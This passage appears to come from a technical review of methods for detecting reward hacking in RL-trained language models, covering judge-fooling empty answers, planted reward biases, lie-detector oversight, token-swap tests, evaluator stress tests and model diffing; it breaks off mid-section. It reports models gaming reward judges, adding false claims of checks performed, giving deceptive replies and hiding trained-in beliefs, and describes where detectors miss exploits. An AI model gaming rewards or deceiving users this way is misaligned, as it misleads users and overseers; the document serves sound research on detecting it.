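In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested the premise about exploitation fairly directly. They trained a small model on mathematics problems, using only a second language model's verdict as the reward. Language models used as judges sometimes accept answers that contain no mathematics, such as a lone symbol or a bare claim to be correct. The small model almost never wrote such answers (19 of 174,760 responses), so the researchers first fine-tuned it to produce 14 kinds of them at low rates.

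For each kind, they multiplied how often the model produced it by how often the judge accepted it, and called the product exposure. An empty answer that the model gives 4% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns a reward in 2.4% of responses. One that the model gives only 0.3% of the time but the judge accepts 90% of the time earns a reward in 0.27% of responses, so training has far fewer chances to reinforce it.

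Exploitation developed in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first kind of answer that the policy exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. An evaluator who knew all the judge's weaknesses but not the model's habits would therefore have predicted the wrong exploit in the other six runs.

Lyu and colleagues trained separate policies on hard problems, which the original model solved once or twice in eight attempts, and on easy ones, which it solved five to seven times. In seven of 12 matched pairs of runs, only the policy trained on hard problems exploited the judge. The reverse never happened. Yet the judges were no easier to fool on the hard problems, accepting the empty answers 14.7% of the time on both sets.

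The explanation lies in the training method, GRPO, which compares each response with others to the same prompt. In a group of eight responses of which the judge accepts a share q, each accepted response gets an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

The advantage determines how strongly training reinforces a response. An empty answer has an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only one of eight responses that the judge accepts, but about 0.5 if it is one of six accepted. Few honest attempts succeed on hard problems, so an empty answer that the judge wrongly accepts gets a larger advantage there.

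This makes hard prompts a sensible place to look for exploitation after GRPO, but it doesn't show that a policy will confine an exploit to them. Each policy was trained on only one set of problems and tested on new problems from the same set. A policy trained on both sets might learn the exploit from the hard problems and then use it on all problems.

The location within the response does not help here either. An answer of one symbol or one short sentence has no middle, so all its divergence is at the opening and the ending.

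A scan of the final policy can also miss an exploit that the policy abandoned during training. In four further runs, the researchers planted two kinds of empty answer, one that the model gave more often and one that the judge accepted more often. The policy exploited the more frequent kind first in all four runs, but in three, the kind the judge accepted more often had replaced it by the end of training.

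### Biases planted in the reward

It is usually hard to tell whether a policy has exploited a reward, because nobody has a perfect measure of quality to compare the reward with. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), a different team from the survey's, avoided this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding known biases to the reward. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a language model grades each response against a list of criteria. They kept this grade as a clean score, and the reward was the clean score plus 0.5 if a second judge found a particular irrelevant feature in the response. A policy that added the feature without improving its responses would therefore raise the reward but not the clean score.

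They planted four biases. The lexical bias rewarded certain words, the tone bias rewarded pleasantries such as good wishes, the self-praise bias rewarded statements that the response was good, and the format bias rewarded a rigid three-part structure. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two tasks, following instructions (VerInstruct) and answering health questions (HealthBench), for a total of eight runs.

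The policy exploited the bias in six of them. It did not exploit the tone bias on VerInstruct or the format bias on HealthBench, perhaps because those features are rare in responses to those tasks. For the other six, the table gives the training step at which exploitation began. Wang and colleagues define this as the first step at which two measures each exceed a threshold: the gap between the reward and the clean score, and the share of top-scoring responses that contain the feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds, so the table gives the most common result and the range. The odds ratio is from the first 60 steps and is above 1 if the feature was more common in good responses than in poor ones.

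| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset (range) | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) | 454 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) | 482 |

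The policy began exploiting a bias sooner when the rewarded feature tended to occur in good responses, presumably because training reinforced the feature along with whatever made those responses good. With only six runs, this pattern is suggestive. If it holds, the earliest exploits would be the hardest to separate from real improvement by location, because the two would most often occur in the same responses and on the same prompts.

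The format feature's frequency also rose more slowly. In the other runs, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of the onset, but in the format run on VerInstruct, it took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. On HealthBench, the lexical feature went from 20% to 60% in 18 steps.

To find out why, the researchers directly asked the original Qwen3-4B for each feature 300 times. It produced the lexical feature every time, the tone feature 98.7% of the time and self-praise 95% of the time, but the three-part structure only 66% of the time. They conclude that the policy was slow to exploit the format bias because the structure was hard for it to produce. The rise from 20% to 30% took about 140 steps whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0, which supports this conclusion. However, the conclusion depends on one format and one task. Bold text is much easier to produce than a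 rigid structure, so a policy might exploit a bias towards it much faster.

Training with the format bias also made the policy worse at following instructions. On IFBench, a separate test of this ability, it scored 27.3%, while the model scored 31.7% before any training and 33.3% after the same training without a planted bias.

In four of the six runs in these experiments, the rewarded feature was mainly a closing phrase or a final remark, such as an invitation to ask more questions or a postscript about how well the response met the request. Suppose that half of all formatting artifacts are also at endings. A cluster at an ending would then be 1.3 times as common under exploitation as among formatting artifacts, so finding one would raise a 20% probability of exploitation to only 25%. Four in six is not a natural frequency, because the researchers chose which features to reward, but it does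 show that the end of a response is an ordinary place for an exploit.

### Dating an exploit from the training log

The detector in the table is a language-model agent that reads the prompts, responses, rewards and grading criteria in the training log for each step, but does not see the clean score or the planted bias. It compares early responses with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what changed, and narrows down when the change began.

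Its estimates were off by 20 steps on average, and by fewer than 8 excluding the format run. In that run, the exploit developed so gradually that an estimate 82 steps late was still within the range of plausible onsets. General-purpose coding agents were less accurate with the same logs. Two simpler monitors, which judged a few responses at each of 16 fixed steps, raised no alarm in three of the six runs. The test provides little evidence about false alarms, because the policy exploited a bias in all six runs.

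This is good evidence that a detector can find when exploitation occurs during training, but it doesn't show that anyone can find where it occurs in text. The detector uses changes in responses over hundreds of steps while the reward rises. A divergence scan compares only two models, and an outside evaluator may have no training log.

Even with the log, some detectors misidentified the differences they found. A version of the agent that used another language model dated the start of self-praise on HealthBench to within one step, but labelled it a format template. One of the coding agents called self-praise a format exploit on both tasks. A postscript about the quality of the answer is repetitive and always comes at the end, so an evaluator who relied on location could easily make the same mistake.

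### A model that began with "Unfortunately"

The most striking habit in a model's responses may have little to do with the behaviour that matters. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) studies a way of training models to be honest. A lie detector uses the model's internal activity to flag suspicious responses for a careful labeller. A cheaper, simulated labeller handles the rest. When the detector misses a lie, this labeller prefers it to the truthful response about 73% of the time. A reward model learns from both labellers' choices and is then used to train the policy by reinforcement learning.

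The researchers asked GPT-4o to look for garbled tokens and repetitive phrasing in the trained policies' replies. The smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began nearly all its replies with "Unfortunately", often followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose". Many of these replies were truthful. In one scenario, a hacker pressed the model to deny that a factory used child labour, but the model told the manager that the factory employed children under 14. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to use a style that earned high rewards regardless of what the reply said.

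A scan would find this habit immediately. If the policy begins with "Unfortunately" 95% of the time and the reference 5% of the time, the KL divergence at the first token is at least 2.6 nats on almost every prompt. A change at the opening that recurs on every topic is formatting according to the argument from location, but the researchers also interpret this one as an exploit, because the reward model favoured it. Both descriptions can be right, and the evaluator still wouldn't know from them whether the replies are honest.

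The smallest Llama model, by contrast, consistently ended its replies with an ordinary, polite offer such as "Would you like more details?", but the published examples are deceptive. In one, a legal document had gone missing before an audit, and the model assured a lawyer that all the evidence was reliable and preserved. Conspicuous habits were almost useless for judging honesty, since across the two model families GPT-4o gave honest and deceptive replies similar scores for artifacts and repetition, with slightly higher averages for the deceptive ones.

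An evaluator should read the replies behind a cluster like this, then scan again without the opening words, since one very large cluster can distract from smaller ones. The second scan can still miss disclosures that the opening leads to, because the reference tends to continue the reply in the same way.

### One type of prompt or all of them

The argument also relies on two unsafe inferences: that a change that recurs across topics is formatting, and that a change on one type of prompt is suspicious. A postscript that praises the answer can raise the reward on any prompt, so an exploit can recur across topics. Harmless layout changes often depend on the content. For example, a policy that has learned to put quantities in a table will do so for recipes but not for poems.

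In one real case, the concentration of a difference in one place did lead to its cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The company traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which the reward had unintentionally favoured such metaphors. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Mentions of goblins were therefore about 78 times as common per response with the personality as without it.

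The difference was concentrated in a template as well as a type of request. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that the personality included a standing instruction to the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". An evaluator who counted uses of "goblin" by template would have found the concentration easily. But the concentration alone would have suggested an innocent explanation, since a model told to be playful might well mention goblins. OpenAI could go further because it knew which reward it had used for that personality and could examine it.

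The habit was reward exploitation, but it was mostly harmless. An evaluator who traces a cluster to a flaw in the reward still has to assess how much harm the behavior does.

The concentration was also temporary. The Decoder reports that a feedback loop during training spread the habit to other modes, which already accounted for a third of the mentions. If the habit had spread evenly, no template would have stood out, even with the same faulty reward.

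### Exploits that the reference already uses

A reward exploit that the policy and the reference use equally often doesn't appear on a map of divergence. This can easily happen when the reference has already been through part of the training.

In the lie-detector study, the reference was a model already trained to imitate the responses labellers chose, some of which were lies. GPT-4o rated 30% of the original model's replies as deceptive and 47% of the reference's, for one 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the detector set to catch about 70% of lies. This increase preceded reinforcement learning, so a scan comparing the final policy with the reference would not show it. The increase also carries over into the final policy. In most of the study's groups of experiments, the reference's rate of undetected deception predicted the final policy's rate about as well as the reward model's preference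 for such deception did.

An evaluator can partly solve this by making a second map that compares the policy with the original model, but the original may have the habit too. Zhang and colleagues found that their starting model, Llama-3-8B, already used a lot of bold text and lists, and that training increased both.

A policy that exploits its reward with some trick diverges very little from its reference if the reference used the trick almost as often. Suppose the policy uses the trick in 65% of its responses, and one token determines whether it does. If the reference used the trick in 5% of responses, the KL divergence at that token is about 1.3 nats. If the reference used it in 60%, the divergence is about 0.005 nats, although the policy exploits its reward just as often in both cases.

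## Which tests can show what a located difference does?

An evaluator who has located a cluster can find out what it does by changing the model's behaviour there and measuring the effect. Without doing this, they can only compare responses that have the located feature with responses that don't, and these may differ in other ways. Suppose a policy ends 60% of its responses with a checklist, and those responses earn a higher reward than the rest. The checklist may have raised the reward, or the policy may add checklists mainly to easy questions, which it answers well anyway. Removing the checklists and rescoring the responses separates the two explanations.

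The evaluator has to measure both the reward and the real quality of the response. If removing the checklist lowers both, the checklist was probably helping the reader. If only the reward falls, the policy was earning reward for a checklist that didn't improve its responses.

### Swapping tokens between two models

When two models differ at particular tokens, the most direct intervention is to swap those tokens. In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team let one model write each response while the other read along. At every position they computed the JS divergence between the two next-token distributions. If it was above a threshold ε, the second model supplied the token:

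$$y_t\sim\begin{cases}\pi_{\mathrm{other}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t}) & \text{if } \mathrm{JS}_t>\varepsilon\\[2pt] \pi_{\mathrm{writer}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the forward direction, the base model generated text, the trained model supplied tokens that altered it, and the base model continued from the altered text. The models swapped roles in the reverse direction. For SimpleRL on AIME 2024, the threshold was 0.03 in the forward direction and 0.05 in the reverse.

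| Training method | Who writes | Changed tokens per response | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Base model | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Trained model | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base model | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Trained model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

The counts exclude positions where both models drew the same token, since the swap changed nothing there. In the first row, the trained model supplied 75 tokens per response, and 38 of them changed the text.

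Some threshold was bound to recover the accuracy, because at a threshold of zero the trained model would supply every token at which the models differ, and the mixture would simply be the trained model. The important finding is how few changed tokens it took. In support of this, accuracy rose much more slowly for the same number of replacements when the team inserted the DAPO model's tokens at random positions.

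The team also stopped swapping after a set number of tokens and let the writer finish alone. In both directions, accuracy changed gradually as they allowed more swaps. The gain was therefore spread over many positions, so an evaluator who reverses the changes in one small cluster should expect a modest effect and will need many responses to detect it.

Most of the base model's substitutes in the reverse direction were plausible, and a reader might well consider many of them interchangeable with the tokens they replaced. They still derailed the reasoning, because the model continues from the exact tokens in the text. So an evaluator can't dismiss a cluster as harmless just because the two versions read alike.

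### Controls for the swap

Inserting any token from another model might damage a response, so a fall in accuracy after a reverse swap doesn't by itself show that the original tokens mattered more than tokens elsewhere. The random-position comparison covers only the forward direction. For a reverse swap, an evaluator should insert the same number of the reference's tokens outside the cluster, at positions where they also change the text.

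A second control keeps the positions and changes the tokens. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) studied four pairs of a base model and a trained version of it. While each base model answered the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500, they inserted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models disagreed. This affected 1–4% of positions and reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly. But the match was practically guaranteed, because both models always chose their most probable token, so the insertions made the base model write what the trained model would have written. The control is more informative. When they instead inserted a random choice from the base model's 20 most probable tokens at the same positions, accuracy was no better than the base model's and often worse.

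They also inserted the trained model's token wherever the base model's entropy was above 1.2, which selects positions without comparing the models. This matched the trained model's accuracy for one pair and came close for another, so a large part of the gain came from positions where the base model's entropy was high. A scan whose baseline adjusts for entropy may miss important changes at these positions, because the baseline already predicts more divergence there.

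### The effect of starting with "Alright"

The swaps above covered the whole response. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that measured preferences for bold text and emojis, also tested a single location, the first word, in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by GRPO on 120 AIME problems, with 16 responses to each. The trained model usually began "Alright, I have this problem", which looks purely stylistic.

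| What wrote the response | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to start with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model, made to start with "Alright, I" | 11.6% |
| "Alright", then the base model's own top token wherever the models disagreed | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's top token wherever they disagreed | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

Opening the answer with one word recovered about a third of the accuracy gain from training. The exact share is uncertain, because adding "I" reduced it to about a sixth, and the base model's accuracy varied between 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run. Even so, an evaluator who classified this opening as formatting would have missed its effect on whether the answers are right.

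The later swaps mattered more. The swapped responses all began with "Alright" too, but they scored 5.2 percentage points higher than responses with only that opening (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.6). Most of the later swaps looked unimportant. In 38 successful responses to problems the base model had always failed, about 75% of the replacements were ordinary wording changes and 12% were changes to mathematical formatting. Zhang and colleagues did not test these types separately, so the counts don't show which replacements produced the correct answers.

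A simple rule that imitates a swap can't replace it either. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, and the base model 0.3 times. When the researchers forced the base model to write "Wait" where it would normally start a new section after a formula, accuracy fell to 4.5%. An evaluator who pasted a suspicious phrase into the reference's responses could get a similarly misleading result, because the policy may use the phrase only where it fits.

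All these experiments measured correct answers to mathematics problems, where the training reward and the real goal almost coincide. The swaps therefore show that small changes can have large effects, but they can't distinguish exploiting the reward from improving at the task. Distinguishing them requires a task where the reward can rise while quality stays the same.

### Changing the format and the content separately

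If the reward comes from a judge, an evaluator can edit finished responses and see how the score changes. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) proposes a test that uses two sets of edits. Five format variants of each response change the layout, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers, but keep the content the same and the length within 5%. Five content variants paraphrase the response or extract its main information but keep the layout.

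Let J be the judge's score, y the response and T(y) a variant of it. The two sensitivities and their ratio are

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{fmt}}=\mathbb{E}\big[J(y)-J(T_{\mathrm{fmt}}(y))\big],\qquad \Delta_{\mathrm{cnt}}=\mathbb{E}\big[J(y)-J(T_{\mathrm{cnt}}(y))\big],$$

$$G=\frac{\Delta_{\mathrm{fmt}}}{\Delta_{\mathrm{fmt}}+\Delta_{\mathrm{cnt}}+\epsilon}$$

where ε is now a small constant that guards against division by zero. A positive Δ means that the response loses points when someone changes it. The test flags a response when G is above 0.6, that is, when format accounts for most of the loss.

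Software checks that each variant keeps the meaning of the original text. The embeddings of the two texts must have a similarity above 0.85, and a second model must give a probability above 0.7 that each text implies the other. Summaries must also keep more than 80% of the key names and terms. About 94% of the format variants and 92% of the content variants passed, and people judged 87% of a sample to be equivalent to the originals. The false positive rate was 18.3% when a format variant failed these checks, compared with 6.2% normally.

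Δ_cnt is meant to measure how the score responds to a change in quality, but the content variants are paraphrases, and a paraphrase that passes the checks has nearly the same quality as the original. A good judge should give both nearly the same score, so Δ_cnt is close to zero and even a slight preference for the original layout pushes G towards 1. A better content variant would keep the layout and introduce a known fault, such as a wrong dose or a missing step. If the score hardly falls, it depends little on the content.

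### What goes wrong with the ratio

Akter and colleagues' claim that G lies between 0 and 1 holds only if neither sensitivity is negative, and one is negative in their example of format exploitation. The table includes their two examples, the averages they report for summaries, and three invented cases. The last column uses the absolute values of both sensitivities.

| Case | Δ_fmt | Δ_cnt | G | G from absolute values |
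|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their legitimate improvement | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Their format exploitation | 0.31 | −0.12 | 1.63 | 0.72 |
| Their averages for summaries | −0.23 | 0.08 | 1.53 | 0.74 |
| Invented | 0.10 | −0.09 | 10 | 0.53 |
| Invented | 0.10 | −0.11 | −10 | 0.48 |
| Invented | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The third row shows a confusion about signs. In the text, format changes such as adding headers *raised* the score by 0.23 on average and paraphrasing *lowered* it by 0.08. By the definitions above, Δ_fmt is then −0.23 and Δ_cnt is 0.08, the opposite signs from the example of format exploitation. Reversing both signs leaves the ratio unchanged, so the ratio can't be used to distinguish the two cases. If removing a response's bullet points lowers its score, the score depended on them, whereas if adding bullet points raises the score, the judge has a weakness that the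 response hadn't yet benefited from.

The ratio is unstable when the sensitivities nearly cancel. Between the fourth and fifth rows, a change of 0.02 in Δ_cnt, which could easily be noise, moves G from 10 to −10 and removes the flag. In the last row, the test flags a response whose score barely depends on anything.

Absolute values keep the ratio between 0 and 1 and leave both of the paper's examples on the same side of the threshold. So the sign problem doesn't overturn those two classifications. It does undermine the paper's theoretical guarantee, which says that if G exceeds the threshold τ, the judge's score exceeds the true quality by at least

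$$\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\,\Delta_{\mathrm{cnt}}-\delta$$

apart from a further deduction for mistakes in the checks. Here δ is an allowance for imperfect variants, up to 0.15. With τ = 0.6 and Δ_cnt = −0.12, the guarantee is only that the gap is at least −0.18, before subtracting δ. This allows the judge to have *underrated* the response. The proof also needs the judge not to underrate the reformatted version, which the stated assumptions don't ensure.

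For a located cluster, it is simpler to report the two sensitivities separately, with their signs and standard errors. The evaluator can then see which way each change moved the score and whether the effect was large enough to matter.

### How well the stress test worked

Akter and colleagues tested their detector on 1,200 cases, 300 each from summarisation, instruction following, safety and long answers with citations. Three people labelled each case. According to the abstract, 74.2% of the flagged cases were exploitation (precision), and the detector found 78.6% of the exploitation cases (recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, is 0.763.

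These figures are identical to those for one of the 32 experimental conditions, in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote summaries for a GPT-4 judge. If the cases are spread evenly, that condition has about 37 of them, including only about seven of exploitation. Several other tables give overall figures of 71.7%, 75.2% and 0.734, and the comparison with other methods uses these:

| Method | F1 |
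|---|---|
| Response length only | 0.534 |
| Counts of bullets and headers | 0.565 |
| Disagreement between reward models | 0.687 |
| Full detector without the stress test | 0.694 |
| Judge with a prompt designed to make it harder to fool | 0.700 |
| Full detector | 0.734 |
| Full detector with the harder-to-fool judge | 0.789 |

The lower figures change the conclusions only a little. About 205 of the 1,200 cases were exploitation, so the full detector would find about 154 of them and raise about 61 false alarms. But its lead over the harder-to-fool judge is 0.034, and with 205 cases the recall alone has a standard error of about 3 points. (The paper also gives 0.734 and 0.534 as AUCs for the stress test and for length. Two different measures are unlikely to match to three digits in both cases, which is another reason for caution.)

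Besides the stress test, the full detector tracks whether the judge's scores still agree with people's and checks the reasoning in the responses. Adding the stress test raised the F1 by about four points, from 0.694 to 0.734.

The paper also reports 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall for the stress test on games and robot-control tasks. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, an earlier paper by the same researchers (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), reports the same two figures for six anomaly detectors on the same number of expert-labelled episodes. None of the six detectors changes a response's format or content and rescores it, so those results are not evidence for the stress test.

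### When a rewrite changes too much

A language model that turns bullet points into prose may also correct typos, adjust the tone or shorten the text. The reward then reflects all of these changes. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by rewriting twice. It turns the bullets into prose, turns that prose back into bullets, and compares the rewards of the two rewrites. Both have been through the rewriter, so side effects such as corrected typos should cancel out.

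For example, suppose the original list scores 7.0, the prose version 7.4 and the second list 7.8. Comparing the original with the prose suggests that the list format lowers the score by 0.4 points, while comparing the two rewrites suggests that it raises the score by 0.4. The results differ because the rewriter's corrections added 0.8 points, which outweighed the judge's preference for lists in the first comparison.

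Reber and colleagues prove that the average of such comparisons is correct under two assumptions. The side effects of rewriting must not depend on its direction, and they must add the same amount to the reward whatever the format. The first assumption fails if the rewriter drops linking sentences when it makes a list but can't restore them when it writes prose. An evaluator can look for this by comparing the lengths of the two rewrites and reading a sample.

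### An independent measure of quality

Neither swapping nor rewriting can identify exploitation if the evaluator only measures the reward. In the two examples from Akter and colleagues, the exploiting response scored 8.2 out of 10 from the judge and 5.1 from people, while the good one scored 8.1 and 7.9. As the policy learned to get higher scores from GPT-4 during training for summaries, the correlation between GPT-4's scores and people's fell from 0.84 to 0.61.

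The stress test alone also misses most exploits that don't depend on layout. It found 14% of confident fabrications, 12% of cases of flattering agreement and 18% of invented citations, because a claim's layout doesn't affect whether it is true. Tracking the agreement between the judge and people found 67–71% of these exploits, because it uses information from outside the judge.

What counts as independent depends on the task. For mathematics it can be the correct answer, and for code it can be a set of tests that were not used to train the policy. For advice, people can try it or check it against reliable sources. A second language model is a weaker choice because it may share the first one's preferences, just as several judges all favor bold text. Layout can sway people too, so an evaluator may want to put all the versions into one format before people rate them, unless the format affects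 how useful the response is.

The evaluator should define quality before seeing the results. Shihab and colleagues had five experts propose a true objective for each task and then rate the proposals over three rounds, until at least 80% of the ratings were favourable. This process is a lot of work for one cluster, but even a single written definition prevents the evaluator from choosing the measure that gives the expected answer.

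### From a cluster to an explanation

None of these studies combined a located cluster, a swap, a rewrite and an independent measure, but an invented case shows how they could be used together. A company trains a policy to answer questions about home networks, using a language model's score out of 10 as the reward. A scan finds a cluster near the end of responses about routers, where the policy often starts a list headed "Checks performed", even though it has no access to the router and can't have checked anything.

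The evaluator writes 400 new router questions. Technicians try the advice on test equipment without knowing which model version produced it, and record whether it solves the problem.

| Version | Average reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 6.9 | 60% |
| Policy | 7.8 | 61% |
| Policy, with the reference's tokens inside the cluster | 7.1 | 61% |
| Policy, with as many of the reference's tokens elsewhere | 7.7 | 60% |
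| Policy, with the list rewritten as prose | 7.9 | 61% |
| The same prose rewritten as a list | 8.0 | 61% |
| That list, with the claims to have checked things removed | 7.2 | 61% |

Swapping tokens inside the cluster removes 0.7 of the policy's 0.9-point lead in reward, while the control swaps remove only 0.1. Based on a comparison of the two rewrites, the list's layout adds about 0.1 to the reward. Removing the false claims lowers the reward by 0.8. The policy is therefore exploiting the judge through the list's content, although the scan located the difference at a heading. The stress test would probably miss this, since neither a new layout nor a paraphrase removes the claims.

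If the swap takes only the heading's first token from the reference, the policy may start the same list one sentence later. The swap rule should therefore apply throughout the region, and the evaluator should confirm that the swap worked by counting how many responses still contain the list.

A finding of "no change in quality" also needs a margin of error. Suppose the policy's original and swapped versions led to different results on 64 of the 400 questions, 32 in each direction. The estimated difference is zero, with a standard error of √64/400, or 2 percentage points, so the list might still help or harm on up to about 4% of questions. If a 4-point benefit would matter, the evaluator needs more questions. Using 1,600 would reduce the standard error to about 1 point.

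### Reading the results

The table covers what can happen when an evaluator reverses the located change and the control swaps have little effect.

| Reward | Independent quality | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | No change | Probably exploitation. Rewrites can show whether the judge rewards the layout or the content. |
| Falls | Rises | Exploitation that makes the responses worse. |
| Falls | Falls | The change brings real improvement, but the reward may also exaggerate it. |
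| No change | No change | Possibly a formatting artifact. The policy may also have another way to earn the same reward, or the swap may have failed. |
| No change | Falls | A real benefit that the reward doesn't register. |
| No change | Rises | A harmful side effect of training, but no sign that this change earns reward. |
| Rises | Any result | The change costs reward. The evaluator should check that this is the reward used in training. |

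If the control swaps have a similar effect, the result says little about the cluster, because the responses may be sensitive to any disturbance.

When both measures fall, the evaluator has to compare the amounts. Suppose reversing the change lowers the reward by 0.7 and the share of problems solved by 2 percentage points. The evaluator can then add ordinary mistakes to the policy's responses until the share solved falls by the same amount. If those mistakes lower the reward by only about 0.1, most of the 0.7 is probably undeserved.

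A cluster may still be part of an exploit when neither measure changes. If the judge gives full credit for either a false claim or a flattering closing line, and the policy uses both, removing one does not change the reward. The evaluator would have to reverse both at once to see the effect. Ten clusters make 45 pairs, so it makes sense to reverse all ten together first and look for the responsible ones only if the reward falls.

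## When do other ways of comparing models work better than a scan?

A scan finds where divergence is higher than expected. An evaluator may instead want to know what the fine-tuning taught the model, whether the model does something harmful once in 10,000 replies, or whether a particular response is an exploit. Other methods can work better for each of these questions, although almost none of them controls false findings.

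### Learning what changed

A scan only works with prompts that bring out the change, and an evaluator who knows nothing about the fine-tuning may not have such prompts. But fine-tuning can also change a model's predictions on unrelated text. For example, a model fine-tuned on documents about cakes may give "cake" a slightly higher probability after almost any words.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, collect these traces. They compare logits, the scores that a model gives every token before converting them into probabilities:

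$$\Delta^{v}(x)=\ell^{v}_{\mathrm{tuned}}(x)-\ell^{v}_{\mathrm{base}}(x)$$

where v is a candidate token and x the text before it. At any one position, ranking tokens by this difference is the same as ranking them by the log ratio of their probabilities. With the recommended settings, both models read the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts. At each of these 30,000 positions, the method notes the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. It then reports the 100 tokens that it noted most often.

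Counting the positions where each token's probability rises can reveal changes that barely affect KL divergence, which gives improbable tokens very little weight. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "cake" in a sentence about football from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100,000. The log ratio is 6.9, but the change adds only about 0.00006 nats to the divergence. Counting will still detect the change if the same token rises at thousands of positions.

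Kocher and colleagues tried this on a Llama model that other researchers had trained on 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, and then trained to hide them. One claim was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. The reported tokens related to at least a third of the 52 claims. "Chocolate" was among the 100 most-raised tokens at 12.5% of positions, and "Kotlin", a programming language, at 14.9%. Other texts produced tokens related to other claims. With school mathematics problems, the list included "odds", which matched a claim about writing probabilities as odds.

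These tokens are only clues to the model's behaviour. An auditor couldn't learn from "Kotlin" alone that the model thinks reward models penalise one particular feature of Kotlin code. The list also contains digits and words such as "for" and "in", and the method would report 100 tokens even for a harmless model. For a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Alright", which reflect a style of reasoning but don't show whether that style is an exploit.

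Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, look for similar traces inside the network. They run both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts, subtract one model's activations from the other's in a middle layer, and average the differences at each position. They translate each average into related tokens, and also add it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model writes. The resulting text resembles the fine-tuning data.

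An agent based on GPT-5 received these results and was asked what the fine-tuning was for. The test covered 33 models with narrow training, such as on false facts about baking or risky financial advice. A question here means one prompt sent to both models.

| What the agent could use | Broad purpose identified | Detailed description |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
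| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions only | 39% | 1% |

The 91% is probably too optimistic for commercial models, whose training data are much more varied. Minder and colleagues suspect the traces are a form of overfitting. All the training examples share a subject, so the model learns a constant push towards it. When they removed this push, all three models they tested got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text.

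Mixing ordinary text into the training data greatly weakens the traces, even at one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning texts. With equal amounts, the agents on average no longer identified even the broad purpose of the fine-tuning. In one small Llama model, the traces vanished at the one-to-ten ratio, but the model also learned the false facts less well. Diff Mining held up better when Kocher and colleagues compared the two methods, though they tested only one model and one subject. The model was a small Qwen trained on false baking facts, with up to twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio, and an agent that used them described the training more accurately.

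An evaluator can also have a language model read both models' responses and describe the differences. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that this worked about as well as a method based on the network's internal features, and usually described behaviour more abstractly. If the evaluator has to defend the finding, the statistically validated descriptions of Pope and colleagues are better because they come with a false discovery rate. A correct description can still leave out the most important difference. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes agents that beat single-model auditors on subtle changes. When tested on a model trained to have a secret behaviour, these agents found other differences from the base model but missed the secret behaviour.

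### Exposing a rare behaviour

Suppose a policy insults the user in one of every 5,000 replies, the reference does so in one of every 500,000, and a single token determines whether the insult begins. An evaluator who samples 1,000 replies from the policy has an 18% chance of seeing at least one insult, and would need about 15,000 replies for a 95% chance.

If no insult appears in the sampled text, a scan can't score the tokens inside one. It can still score the position where an insult could have started, because the exact KL divergence includes unsampled tokens, but the divergence there is only about 0.0007 nats. If the insult also depends on a trigger phrase that none of the prompts contains, even this small divergence may be missing.

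The interpretability company Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) proposes exaggerating the change until it becomes common:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{amplified}}=\ell_{\mathrm{after}}+\alpha\,(\ell_{\mathrm{after}}-\ell_{\mathrm{before}})$$

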